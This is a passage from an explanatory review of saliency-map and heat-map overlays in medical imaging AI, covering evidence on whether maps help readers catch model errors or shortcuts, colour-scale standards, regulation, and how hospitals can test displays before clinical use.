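That result is a reason not to reject all explanations. Readers can check a chain of reasoning against the scan step by step, but a coloured patch only gives them a location to check.

### Where maps do help

The case for maps is strongest when the relevant features are hard to notice. Taly and colleagues found that maps added to the benefit of predicted grades in three situations: when the patient had the disease but the model was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when the eye had advanced disease with features that doctors often miss. Scars from earlier laser treatment are one such feature. A doctor who overlooks them may recognise them at once when a map highlights the area, and can then assess them without relying on the AI.

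Bernstein and colleagues found similar evidence. When the sham AI correctly labelled a cancer, radiologists recommended a follow-up scan more often if it also drew a box. The session order may have contributed here too, but on these films the radiologists at least saw a box in one condition and not in the other.

Less experienced readers often gain more from AI, as the residents did in the pneumothorax study. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents from 56.9% to 61.6% and of senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%. The consultants' rise from 68.5% to 70.5% was not significant. Neither study tested AI without marks. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports a different pattern for diabetic eye disease. With assistance, general ophthalmologists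 only matched the model, while retina specialists started to exceed it.

Overlays may do the most harm to the readers who could benefit most from them. Performance fell most among inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and among students in Rainey and colleagues'. A department that gives an overlay to its trainees because they need the most help should expect them to be the worst at rejecting its mistakes.

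The evidence is mixed on whether maps also save time by shortening the search. Sayres and colleagues found that assistance increased grading time. The time then fell over the course of the experiment, most sharply with heat maps, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the increase. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) reports faster and more accurate screening for early diabetic eye disease. Its model is interpretable by design, so the result may not extend to methods that explain a model afterwards, such as Grad-CAM or integrated gradients. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, physicians rated boxes well for speed (3.36 out of 5) and heat maps worst (2.06), but nobody timed the physicians.

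*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had introduced Lunit's chest X-ray software. The doctors found the heat map useful for locating a single abnormality, and one said that it "tends to focus your attention". But another said he couldn't make a decision when a film had many abnormalities and "the whole heat map lights up".

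The clinic's settings probably contributed to this. The clinic had lowered the software's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss less disease, and over ten weeks the software classed 410 of 587 films as abnormal. Several doctors said that it flagged too much and that they preferred to wait for the radiologist's report. They also wanted a comparison with the patient's previous film, which the map couldn't give them. Pneumonia that is clearing up still shows as abnormal on the map, but a doctor deciding whether the treatment is working needs to know what has changed since the last film.

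## Using a map to catch a model's mistakes

Müller found that maps help more often when people judge the AI than when they judge the image, so catching a model's errors ought to suit them well. A reviewer would follow a simple rule: if the model looked in the wrong place, distrust the answer. The rule needs four things to be true:

- The map faithfully shows what influenced the score.
- When the answer is wrong, the map usually highlights the wrong place.
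- When the answer is right, the map usually doesn't.
- The reviewer can tell a misplaced map from a well-placed one.

The rule is most useful when a map highlights an area entirely outside the relevant anatomy, such as a corner of the film, because anyone can recognise that as the wrong place. If the map highlights healthy lung, a reviewer can only recognise the mistake after deciding where the disease is. By then the reviewer has made the diagnosis and has little need of the map.

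### Maps that accuse the wrong feature

Even a map that highlights a hospital marker doesn't prove that the model used it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays of children's hands. They trained one model that relied on the tag to judge bone maturity and another that ignored it, then compared each model's maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that showed only the tag.

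For plain gradients, the similarity (SSIM) was 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the model that ignored it. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the second model relied on it too. With guided backpropagation, the figures were 0.81 and 0.61. The difference was clearer, but the false evidence against the second model was also stronger.

### A test at two new hospitals

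Researchers don't need to recruit reviewers to check whether wrong answers come with misplaced maps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vision transformer divides each film into patches and combines them by attention. They tested both classifiers on other NIH films and on films from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

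Each model made 303,768 decisions on the 25,554 test films, each about one finding on one film. Several radiologists had agreed on the diagnoses at Stanford and Hanoi. Software extracted the NIH diagnoses from old reports, so some findings counted as errors there are probably correct. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were counted as wrong, depending on the model and the site.

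The researchers measured each map's placement by its anatomical enrichment:

E = share of the map's total that lies in the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the film and contains 93% of the map's total, E is 0.93/0.60, or 1.55. E is 1 for a map spread evenly over the film and 0 for a map confined to a corner marker. Because the chest region included both lungs and the heart, E can't show that a map highlights the wrong lung. It does measure misplacement that a reviewer could spot without first making the diagnosis.

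They then tested how well E separated correct positive findings from false alarms, and compared it with the model's confidence, measured by how far the score was above the threshold. The table gives the results for the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the effect of adding placement to a detector that already used the model's confidence and its consistency when the film was flipped left to right.

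| Site | AUC from placement | AUC from confidence | Change from adding placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At NIH and Stanford, the map's placement was no better than guessing at catching mistakes. For the transformer, placement scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at all three sites, while the model's confidence scored at least 0.646. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding placement to confidence, for either model at any site.

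Adding map placement made the detector worse in Hanoi, even though placement was somewhat informative there. Chapagai and colleagues had tuned the detector at NIH, where, at equal confidence, findings with better-placed maps were slightly more often wrong. Good placement therefore made the detector slightly more likely to flag a finding as wrong, but in Hanoi good placement went with correct answers. Retuning the detector on Hanoi's own diagnoses gave no significant improvement either.

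The reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart always fall well inside the chest. If the model is usually right about enlarged hearts at one hospital and usually wrong at another, good placement will seem to predict correct answers at the first and errors at the second, even though it can't separate a correct heart finding from a false one. The data fit this explanation, since the median AUC within single findings was close to chance, at 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

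A reviewer in Hanoi who kept only the more confident half of the convolutional network's positive findings would have cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the best-placed maps would have cut it to 50%. At NIH, choosing by placement would have raised the share from 64% to 65%.

The arithmetic of Grad-CAM helps to explain the failure. Many convolutional networks, including this one, average each feature map and then add up the averages with fixed weights. For such a network, the map before the software removes negative values obeys an exact rule:

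sum of the map = number of cells × (raw score − a constant)

On this network's 10×10 grid, the map's values add up to 200 whenever the raw score is two units above the constant, regardless of how they are arranged. The map passed the randomisation test and does reflect the model, but it is the score spread over the film. The network gives a confident false alarm only when it detects strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct alarm.

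The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated in the chest for missed findings than for findings that were truly absent, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the missed findings as cases where real evidence fell just short of the threshold. Most of this information is already in the score, though using the map's placement improved detection by 0.024 to 0.052 in some tests with local retuning. A reviewer would rarely benefit, because products that draw colour only above a threshold show nothing on these films.

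The study's main gap is that no radiologist looked at the maps, and one might notice an odd shape or a highlighted rib that E does not capture. Confidence is also only a modest guide to errors. But the test covered two kinds of network and three sites, and LIME and another attribution method, SHAP, gave broadly similar results on smaller samples. The results are strong evidence that reviewers should not be reassured when the colour falls on the chest.

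### Sensible maps on wrong answers, and the reverse

A saliency map can highlight a sensible area even when the model's answer is wrong. In Gandomkar and colleagues' lung CT study, 36 radiologists seldom agreed on what a map highlighted. The model misclassified five of the 20 cases, including three benign cases that it called malignant. In those three, most of the radiologists labelled the highlighted area as a nodule, and they used suspicious terms such as "lobulated" and "adenocarcinoma" more often than for the benign cases the model got right. The highlighted area was a reasonable one to examine, so its location did not reveal that the model had misclassified it.

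In the other two cases the model called a cancer benign. The radiologists' descriptions of these cancers didn't differ significantly from their descriptions of correctly classified ones. Gandomkar and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that radiologists can disregard a wrong "benign", but two cases are too few to show that. The radiologists also knew the model's verdict, which may have led them to describe the false alarms in suspicious terms, and they saw only a single slice of each scan. The study had no comparison group working without maps, so it can't establish whether the maps helped or misled the radiologists.

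Maps are often misplaced even when the model's answer is right. When Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network correctly reported a finding at Stanford, the peak of the map fell outside the radiologists' outline 31% of the time, compared with 85% for the transformer. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes maps of correct COVID-19 diagnoses that highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations as well as the lungs. A reviewer who rejected every answer with a misplaced map would therefore reject many correct ones.

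### How many alarms would be true

Base rates make this worse when the model is usually right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model reads 1,000 films and gets 100 wrong, and that the map looks misplaced on 50% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones.

| | Map looks misplaced | Map looks fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Model right | 270 | 630 | 900 |
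| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The reviewer sees 320 misplaced maps, and the model's answer is wrong in 50 of those cases. The chance of an error is therefore about 16% when the map is misplaced, compared with 10% overall. It falls to 7% when the map looks fine, but half of all the errors are in that group. Rejecting every answer with a misplaced map would discard 270 correct answers to catch 50 wrong ones. Rereading those films would be safer, but it would mean a second look at nearly a third of the workload.

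These invented percentages are also optimistic, because they correspond to an AUC of 0.60, which placement exceeded only for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The rule works better when errors are common. If 57% of the model's positive findings were false, as in Hanoi, about 69% of alarms would be correct at the same 50% and 30% rates, but the reviewer would already have good reason to check every positive finding.

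### Whether people can tell the difference

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, came close to testing the whole rule. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each read 80 films. The AI suggested one finding per film and was right 70% of the time. The readers saw the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation or with both. Three radiologists had separately rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

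Readers did 4.9 percentage points worse than with no explanation when a poor map led them to reject a right answer or a good map led them to accept a wrong one. When the map's quality matched the answer's, a map and text together improved accuracy, by 4.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 6.3 according to another. Accuracy with maps alone was 4.5 points lower than with the combination, so maps alone improved it by two points at most. Across all films, the four conditions didn't differ significantly.

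People evidently do respond to a map's quality, as the rule requires, but they respond just as readily when the map is misleading. Wrong answers in this experiment generally had much worse explanations, but a radiologist who knows that a film shows no pneumonia will naturally rate any map of the pneumonia as poor, and a reviewer in a clinic doesn't have that knowledge. However, when the suggestion was wrong, readers who saw only maps were 6.2 points more accurate than those who saw only written explanations.

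Researchers can also test people's understanding by having them predict what a classifier will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half the participants also saw saliency maps of those examples. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

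The network got only six of the 14 photographs right, and participants were poor at predicting its errors. The paper's results section gives their success rate as 36.7% for missed animals and 46.9% for false detections, but its conclusion gives 43.8% and 49.2%. The first pair of figures most likely covers all participants, and the second only those who saw maps. If so, the group without maps scored about 30% and 45%, and nearly all of the maps' benefit was in predicting the network's mistakes.

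That would count in favour of maps, but even with them, people did worse than chance on the images the network got wrong, because they expected it to be right too often. Alqaraawi and colleagues also caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about each type of error. Participants never saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so the experiment tests what people learn about a model from examples, not whether they can spot a mistake from its map.

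Maps can also make a known mistake harder to understand. In the second experiment of *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), crowd workers tried to identify the wrong label a model had given an image. They succeeded 73% of the time without visual explanations and 63% with them. The explanations lowered accuracy most when the model had confused similar objects or relied on the background, even though a map should show when a model relies on the background.

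Noticing a model's bad reason doesn't always stop people from following the model. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians followed a biased model even when its explanations pointed to irrelevant features.

### Shortcuts found across many films

Maps have a better record at finding faults in a whole model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) studied 158,323 chest films from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so a model could score well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

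The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of films from these two systems. They averaged its maps over 100 NIH films and found strong signals in the corners. Individual maps showed that the network had learned to detect the metal tokens that technicians place on the film to mark left or right.

The maps in this famous example of a shortcut came from the network that identified hospitals, not from one that detected pneumonia. They show that the shortcut was available, and other evidence suggests that pneumonia models used it. A model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those hospitals but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. Covering the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average any one of 36 of the map's 49 regions was enough for the network to identify the hospital with at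 least 95% certainty.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained COVID-19 detectors the way several published models had been built, with positive films taken mostly from scientific articles and websites and negative films from NIH. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

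DeGrave and colleagues supplemented the maps with other experiments. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, which changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also trained generative models to make negative films look positive, and these models often added or removed markers. The detectors lost half their performance on films from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require such explanations before using a model, partly because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work at other hospitals, so an external test can fail to reveal them.

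A fault of this kind is easier to find than a single wrong answer because it recurs. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.2 to the map's value in one corner, where the value normally varies between films with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nobody could notice the shortcut on one film. Averaging over 100 films reduces the random variation to 0.5/√100, or 0.05, so the 0.2 stands out. Developers can also choose which films to compare and test their suspicion by editing the image, which a radiologist with a patient waiting can't do.

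The two tasks also require different conclusions. A model that recognises Mount Sinai's films and diagnoses pneumonia more often in them will often be right. A highlighted token is therefore a good reason to keep that model out of other hospitals, but it is weak evidence that the model's answer for this patient is wrong.

Even developers may need to suspect a particular shortcut before a map helps them find it. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps could reveal a visible tag when testers already suspected it and used films that contained it. Maps of films without the tag gave little warning, and a blurred background was hard to detect in any case. They also ran an experiment with 200 people and a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps didn't clearly reject a model that relied on a shortcut, even after being told about possible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*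 (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts that nobody suspected.

### When jet draws the eye away from the marker

Colour can undermine the rule even if the map is faithful and the model used a marker. Suppose a map peaks at 1.0 on a marker in the corner and reaches 0.62 on a second patch over the lung. The jet colour scale shows the peak in dark red (lightness 25) and the lung patch in bright yellow (lightness about 97). The reviewer may look at the lung, where they expect to find disease anyway, and the map will seem to support the diagnosis.

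Blending can keep that contrast. At 40% opacity, lightness is about 12 for the dark red over a dark corner (grey level 20) and about 65 for the yellow over lung (grey level 100).

The effect is limited because jet also puts a yellow ring around the dark red peak. After blending, the ring has a lightness of about 46, and an attentive reviewer should notice it, though it will be less obvious if the edge of the film cuts it off. Viridis would avoid the problem because the marker would have the lightest colour on the map.

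No experiment appears to have tested whether the jet colour map makes reviewers miss a highlighted marker. The closest is Labarta and colleagues' online study of labelled photographs, which didn't include jet, medical images or clinicians. It also gives little reason to think that colour was the main obstacle. If the paper counts "the label is correct" as a positive answer, participants accepted about 70% of the classifier's correct labels and 67% of its wrong ones.

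## Choosing and testing a display before clinical use

Someone at the hospital or the manufacturer has to approve an overlay before clinicians use it. Published standards cover monitors and some maps of measurements, but manufacturers decide how a saliency map looks. Regulators expect manufacturers to explain and test their displays but don't prescribe colours, so whoever approves a display has to test it themselves. Most of the checks are quick, but a proper test with readers is a large project.

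### The agreed colours for MRI relaxation maps

MRI specialists have agreed on colours for relaxation maps, which show T1, T2 and related times in milliseconds. *Color-map recommendation for MR relaxometry maps* (Fuderer, Wichtmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a committee polled 81 experts over four rounds. The committee gave them an anonymous summary after each round and counted 75% agreement as consensus.

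The recommended colour scales are Lipari for T1 and Navia for T2 and T2*, in every part of the body. Both are perceptually uniform, and they look different enough that a reader can tell at once which type of map is on the screen. Every map should have a colour bar with readable numbers and units. Pixels without a valid measurement should be black, and the colour for the lowest valid value has to differ visibly from black, so that nobody mistakes missing data for a low value.

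The committee also made both scales logarithmic, so that equal ratios between values appear as equal differences in colour. On a linear scale from 10 to 1,000 ms, the step from 20 to 30 ms takes up 1% of the colours and the step from 200 to 300 ms takes up 10%. On a logarithmic scale, each takes up about 9%. This suits relaxation times, because a 10 ms change means much more at 20 ms than at 290 ms.

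The consensus is weaker than the word suggests. Only 72% of respondents supported Navia, and the committee accepted it because just two of the 50 opposed it. Support for the logarithmic scale reached 76% after the committee put a clearer question to eight people who hadn't supported it, and three of them changed their minds. The panel never agreed on whether to fix the range of values, so two hospitals that both use Lipari can show the same T1 value in different colours. Fuderer and colleagues calculated that neighbouring colours differ more on their scales than on a grey one, but they haven't tested whether anyone reads the maps better.

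One expert on the panel rejected the whole approach and wanted colour to distinguish normal from abnormal tissue. The committee replied that such a picture would be an interpretation of the map and would need its own scale. The distinction is also useful for AI, because an anomaly map is an interpretation, unlike a relaxation map, which is a measurement.

Nothing comparable exists for saliency maps. *Colour map displays* (deSouza, Fuderer and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, says that colour schemes in radiology usually follow personal preference or the software's default settings, and that agreement is becoming more important as AI outputs enter routine work. Manufacturers have no agreed colour scale, range, opacity or label for a saliency overlay, and no agreed measure of a map's quality. As *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out, two products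 can therefore both advertise explanations that a buyer can't meaningfully compare.

A developer can still borrow three things from the relaxation maps: the numbered bar, a separate sign for missing values, and a colour scale that readers associate with only one type of map. If saliency maps had their own colours, a reader would be less likely to mistake one for a map of blood flow. But black would hide the scan on an overlay, so it would be better to leave pixels with missing values clear and outline the area that the software analysed.

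Even if MRI specialists agree on a display range, nobody can reuse it for saliency maps. The meaning of a saliency value of 0.7 depends on the model, the method and the normalisation, whereas a T1 of 1,000 ms is the same quantity in every hospital.

### Colour tables and monitors

DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images, has a way to fix an image's colours. Gorman and colleagues describe the steps in their slide viewer. The viewer first converts each value v to a position in a table of 256 colours:

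position = 255 × (v − lowest displayed value) / (highest displayed value − lowest displayed value)

The viewer looks up each value's colour in a colour table, and values outside the range get the first or last colour. If there are several coloured images, the viewer blends them. If another device made the colour table, the viewer also uses an ICC profile, a file that describes a device's colours, to convert the colours for the screen.

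A manufacturer can fix the colours by putting a colour table in the DICOM file, whether the colour scale is good or bad. Users can still change the range of values that the table covers, which can alter the picture as much as changing the colours would. With a range of 0 to 3, a value of 0.6 lands at position 51 in the table, which is blue on the jet colour scale. With a range of 0 to 1, the same value lands at position 153, which is yellow.

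Monitors are another source of variation. Radiology monitors follow DICOM's greyscale standard, the GSDF. The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft, *Guidelines for Image Viewing and Reporting Systems, Diagnostic Displays* (2026), would require monitors for primary diagnosis to stay within 10% of that standard and those for other clinical review within 20%, with a check at least once a year.

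The International Color Consortium's *Visualization of medical content on color display systems* (2016, revised 2023) states that there is no agreed standard for the colour characteristics of radiology displays. The consortium treats the colours in AI overlays, like those in PET images, as a code for numbers, and recommends sRGB, the usual standard for computer screens, where different displays have to match. The Royal College draft also recommends sRGB. It mentions AI overlays as a growing source of colour in radiology but doesn't say how they should look.

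According to the draft, exact colours matter less than exact greys because clinicians can change the colour scale themselves. That is reasonable for a PET scan, but less so for an AI overlay with fixed colours, where a particular shade may mean that a score has passed a threshold.

The evidence on colour calibration is mixed. Researchers have tried extending the greyscale standard so that steps in colour also look more equal. The consortium cites one study that found no significant difference in how well people detected features in nuclear medicine images, and others that found higher accuracy with PET/CT or fewer errors in reading values from a rainbow scale. A hospital doesn't need to buy new monitors on this evidence, but it should check the overlay on every type of screen that clinicians will use, including ordinary ward monitors.

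### What regulators ask for

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA jointly published a set of non-binding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators want manufacturers to explain what a device is for, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. They also see value in explaining the basis for an output when that information is available and easy to understand. The principles also cover instructions for local acceptance testing and prompt notice when the manufacturer changes the device, both of which a hospital can use directly when buying software.

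The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft, deals with overlays more specifically. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe any heat map or overlay that users can switch on and off, who controls the settings, how users know which settings are active, and how the settings could affect their decisions. In an appendix, the FDA comes closer than the other regulators to requiring a reader test of a heat map. It warns that a poorly designed explanation or visualisation could "significantly mislead users" and advises manufacturers to validate such displays with appropriate tests.

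American law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however well a heat map explains the software's output.

In the European Union, the AI Act classes many medical AI products as high-risk. Manufacturers must make these products transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to override it and to stay aware of automation bias. The Act gives patients no right to an explanation of an individual result from a medical device.

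These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law. It leaves two further uncertainties:

- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's duties there. The transparency and oversight duties are among those it may limit.
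- Once a manufacturer has sold one unit of a model before the 2028 date, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include software for some public hospitals.

A hospital that buys a heat map product in 2029 therefore can't assume that anyone has assessed it under the new rules. Hospitals that use AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it, although they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

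None of these texts specifies a colour scale, an opacity or a way of normalising a map. A jet overlay with no colour bar could comply with all of them if the manufacturer explained it and had evidence that users understood it.

### Five checks before the reader test

The checks below are ordered from least to most work, so that a hospital doesn't spend radiologists' time on a display with an obvious fault. The pass marks in the table are suggestions, as no regulator has set any.

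| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Feed in a smooth ramp of values | Lightness moves in one direction only, and every step is between half and one and a half times the average step |
| Show two maps of the same shape with peaks of 0.03 and 3.0 | The two look clearly different, or a label on the screen states that colours are relative to each image |
| View the display in greyscale and under simulated colour blindness | Someone who hasn't seen the original can put five patches in order from lowest to highest value |
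| Switch the overlay off | One action restores the plain scan at the same position and zoom |
| Swap in another patient's map | The software refuses it, and in a blind test a reviewer correctly sorts at least 26 of 40 maps into own and swapped |

For a ramp test, the tester replaces the saliency map with values that rise evenly from left to right, lays it over a plain grey image and looks for bands. People who are used to the scale can easily miss bands, so the tester should also take a screenshot and measure the lightness (L*) at nine evenly spaced points. Lightness should change in one direction and in roughly equal steps. Jet fails on both counts, because its lightness rises and then falls, and its steps range from 0 to 36 L* units, with an average of about 20. A diverging scale may reverse once, at zero, and the tester should judge each half separately. The ramp also shows where the software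 starts to add colour, which should match the cut-off in the manual. The tester can also leave a block of values missing from the ramp, which should look different from a block of zeros.

An anomaly map should fail if it shows two peaks of different abnormality in the same red, because its colour is supposed to show how abnormal the tissue is. A saliency map that does this can pass if it carries a label such as "colours show relative influence within this image". The tester should also load a few films on which the model found nothing. If these show full red with no warning, reviewers will think the model found something.

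**Greyscale and colour blindness.** Free software can simulate the common colour-vision deficiencies. The tester cuts out patches with the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, shuffles them and asks a colleague to rank them. In greyscale, jet's patches have lightness values of 13, 55, 91, 67 and 25, so the colleague would rank the highest value second from the bottom. A diverging scale can't pass in greyscale, so it needs numbers or outlines as well. A simulation can't replace testing with a colleague who has the deficiency. Fuderer and colleagues regret that only one member of their panel reported being colour-blind.

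The tester should try switching the overlay on and off on films with faint findings, in the viewer that clinicians will use. Many hospitals run AI products through another company's platform, and the Royal College draft warns that some of the manufacturer's content may be lost as a result. An opacity slider that worked in the sales demonstration may be missing from the radiologist's screen. The tester should also save a screenshot and check that it shows whether the overlay was on and at what opacity.

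The **swapped-map check** uses archived films on a test system. The tester first confirms that the software blocks any attempt to lay one patient's map over another patient's scan. The tester then bypasses that block and shows a reviewer 40 films, half with their own map and half with the map of another patient who has the same finding on the same side. The reviewer judges whether each map belongs to its film. Someone who guessed would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time.

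If reviewers can't tell the two apart, the map gives them no recognisable information about this patient. This is a realistic outcome, since Arun and colleagues found that a single average picture of where pneumonia occurs matched the disease better than most saliency maps. Passing this test doesn't prove that the map is faithful, so the hospital should also ask the manufacturer for evidence of faithfulness, such as results from weight randomisation and from tests that hide the highlighted region, for the exact version on sale.

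Some commercial products don't accept test data, in which case the hospital can ask the manufacturer to run the checks and send the screenshots. If the manufacturer refuses to show a ramp on its own colour scale, the hospital has good reason to consider other products.

### Testing readers with wrong AI outputs

The reader test has to compare two displays that differ only in whether they include the overlay. One group sees the AI's finding and score as text, and the other sees the same text with the overlay. The films should come from the hospital's archive and have diagnoses confirmed by a biopsy, a CT scan or later events.

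The wrong outputs in the test should be the product's own mistakes, shown with the maps it actually produced. Invented mistakes would need invented maps, and readers may find it easier or harder to recognise that those are misleading. The set should include misses as well as false alarms, because an unmarked image can also mislead a reader. Readers should be told that the software makes mistakes, but not how often. An error rate of one in five is probably higher than they would meet in practice and may make them more suspicious than usual.

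The test needs to measure separately how often readers reach the right diagnosis when the AI is wrong and how often they do so when it is right. A display that made readers distrust all of the AI's output would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers set the study protocol and the analysis before beginning a validation study. Hospitals should do the same, or they'll be tempted to pick whichever result favours the product they already like.

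If the same readers use both displays, half should start with one and half with the other, with at least several weeks between the two sessions so that they forget the films. Trainees' results should be analysed separately if there are enough of them, since wrong advice sways trainees most.

### How many readings the test needs

Suppose readers catch 60% of the AI's errors with text alone, and the hospital wants to know whether the heat map lowers this to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a fall of this size. The number of readings of wrong outputs in each group is

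n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p is their average, 0.525. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The formula gives

n = (1.384 + 0.586)² / 0.0225 ≈ 173

Only readings of wrong outputs count towards the 173. If one output in five is wrong, each group must make 865 readings in total.

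The formula also assumes that the readings are independent, as if a different reader judged a different film each time. In practice each reader judges many films, and a trusting reader tends to be trusting throughout. The usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs per reader and ρ is the correlation between two readings by the same person. With 20 wrong outputs per reader and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 338 readings of wrong outputs, or 17 readers. With two groups and 100 films per reader, that makes 3,400 readings.

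Reusing the same films also limits the test's precision, because the map may mislead readers on some films and help them on others. Suppose its effect varies between films with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A test with 20 wrong outputs then has a standard error of at least 20/√20, or 4.5 points, however many readers take part. Detecting a 15-point fall with 80% power requires a total standard error of no more than about 5.4 points. With 80 wrong outputs, the variation between films contributes only 2.2 points.

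A single hospital will rarely be able to run a test this large. With five readers per group, 20 wrong outputs each and the same correlation, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 27 points, before any allowance for reused films. The test can be smaller if the same people read with both displays, because differences between readers partly cancel out. Even so, the manufacturer, or several hospitals together, should run the main test, though a small local test can still reveal a display that confuses nearly everyone.

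Before the test, the hospital should decide the largest fall in reader accuracy it could accept, and approve the display only if the 95% confidence interval excludes anything worse. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, because a tiny study would almost always give that result. If the map makes no difference, excluding a 15-point fall takes about 170 independent readings per group, and excluding a 5-point fall takes about 1,500. The same rule should apply to the films on which the AI is right.

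Approval also shouldn't be permanent. The Royal College draft calls for user training and regular audits of AI outputs. The five quick checks are worth repeating after every software update and any change to the hospital's viewer or platform.

### Alternatives to a heat map

A heat map that fails can often give way to something simpler.

| Display | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Hides part of the scan's contrast | Little or no gain over the AI's answer alone in most medical experiments |
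| Contour | Needs a cut-off, which sets its size | Laypeople responded to a map's quality about as well as with heat maps; effect on diagnoses unclear |
| Box | Needs a model that can locate findings, and often boxes drawn by experts to train it | Fewer missed cancers than with a label alone, in a study of five radiologists with a fixed session order |
| Finding and score as text | Almost none | Gave nearly all of the benefit in the eye-disease experiment |
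| Uncertainty display | Several runs or several models per scan | Confidence identified false alarms better than map placement did; effect on readers unclear |

Contours are the easiest change to make, because the software already has the map and only has to draw a line at a chosen value. They also don't depend on a colour scale. But a contour drawn from a coarse Grad-CAM grid looks more precise than the underlying map, so developers should use contours mainly with models trained to outline disease.

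Readers can see that a box marks only an approximate location. Boxes suit readers who want to know where to look and don't need to know why the model gave its score. The main drawback is the work needed for training, since experts may have to mark the disease on thousands of films.

An uncertainty display instead helps a reviewer judge how far to rely on the AI for a particular patient. One method, the deep ensemble, trains several models separately and compares their scores. Five models might score one film 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and another 0.45, 0.70, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.99. Both films average 0.81, but the models disagree much more about the second, so a radiologist should read it with more care. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single model many times, with different parts switched off at random. This avoids the extra training but still requires repeated runs for every scan.

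Five models trained on the same films can agree and still be wrong, because they can all learn the same shortcut. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* adds that a system can't determine whether its uncertainty estimates still hold in a new setting. A hospital should therefore check on its own films that the outputs marked uncertain are wrong more often than the others. This takes much less work than a reader test, because it needs only the software's outputs and the confirmed diagnoses.

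A hospital can also approve a product with no map. In a joint statement by Brady and colleagues, five radiology societies suggest that software whose workings are hard to explain may need stronger evidence of performance, including tests at other centres and trials in conditions close to everyday use. Such results offer more reassurance than a convincing heat map alone.
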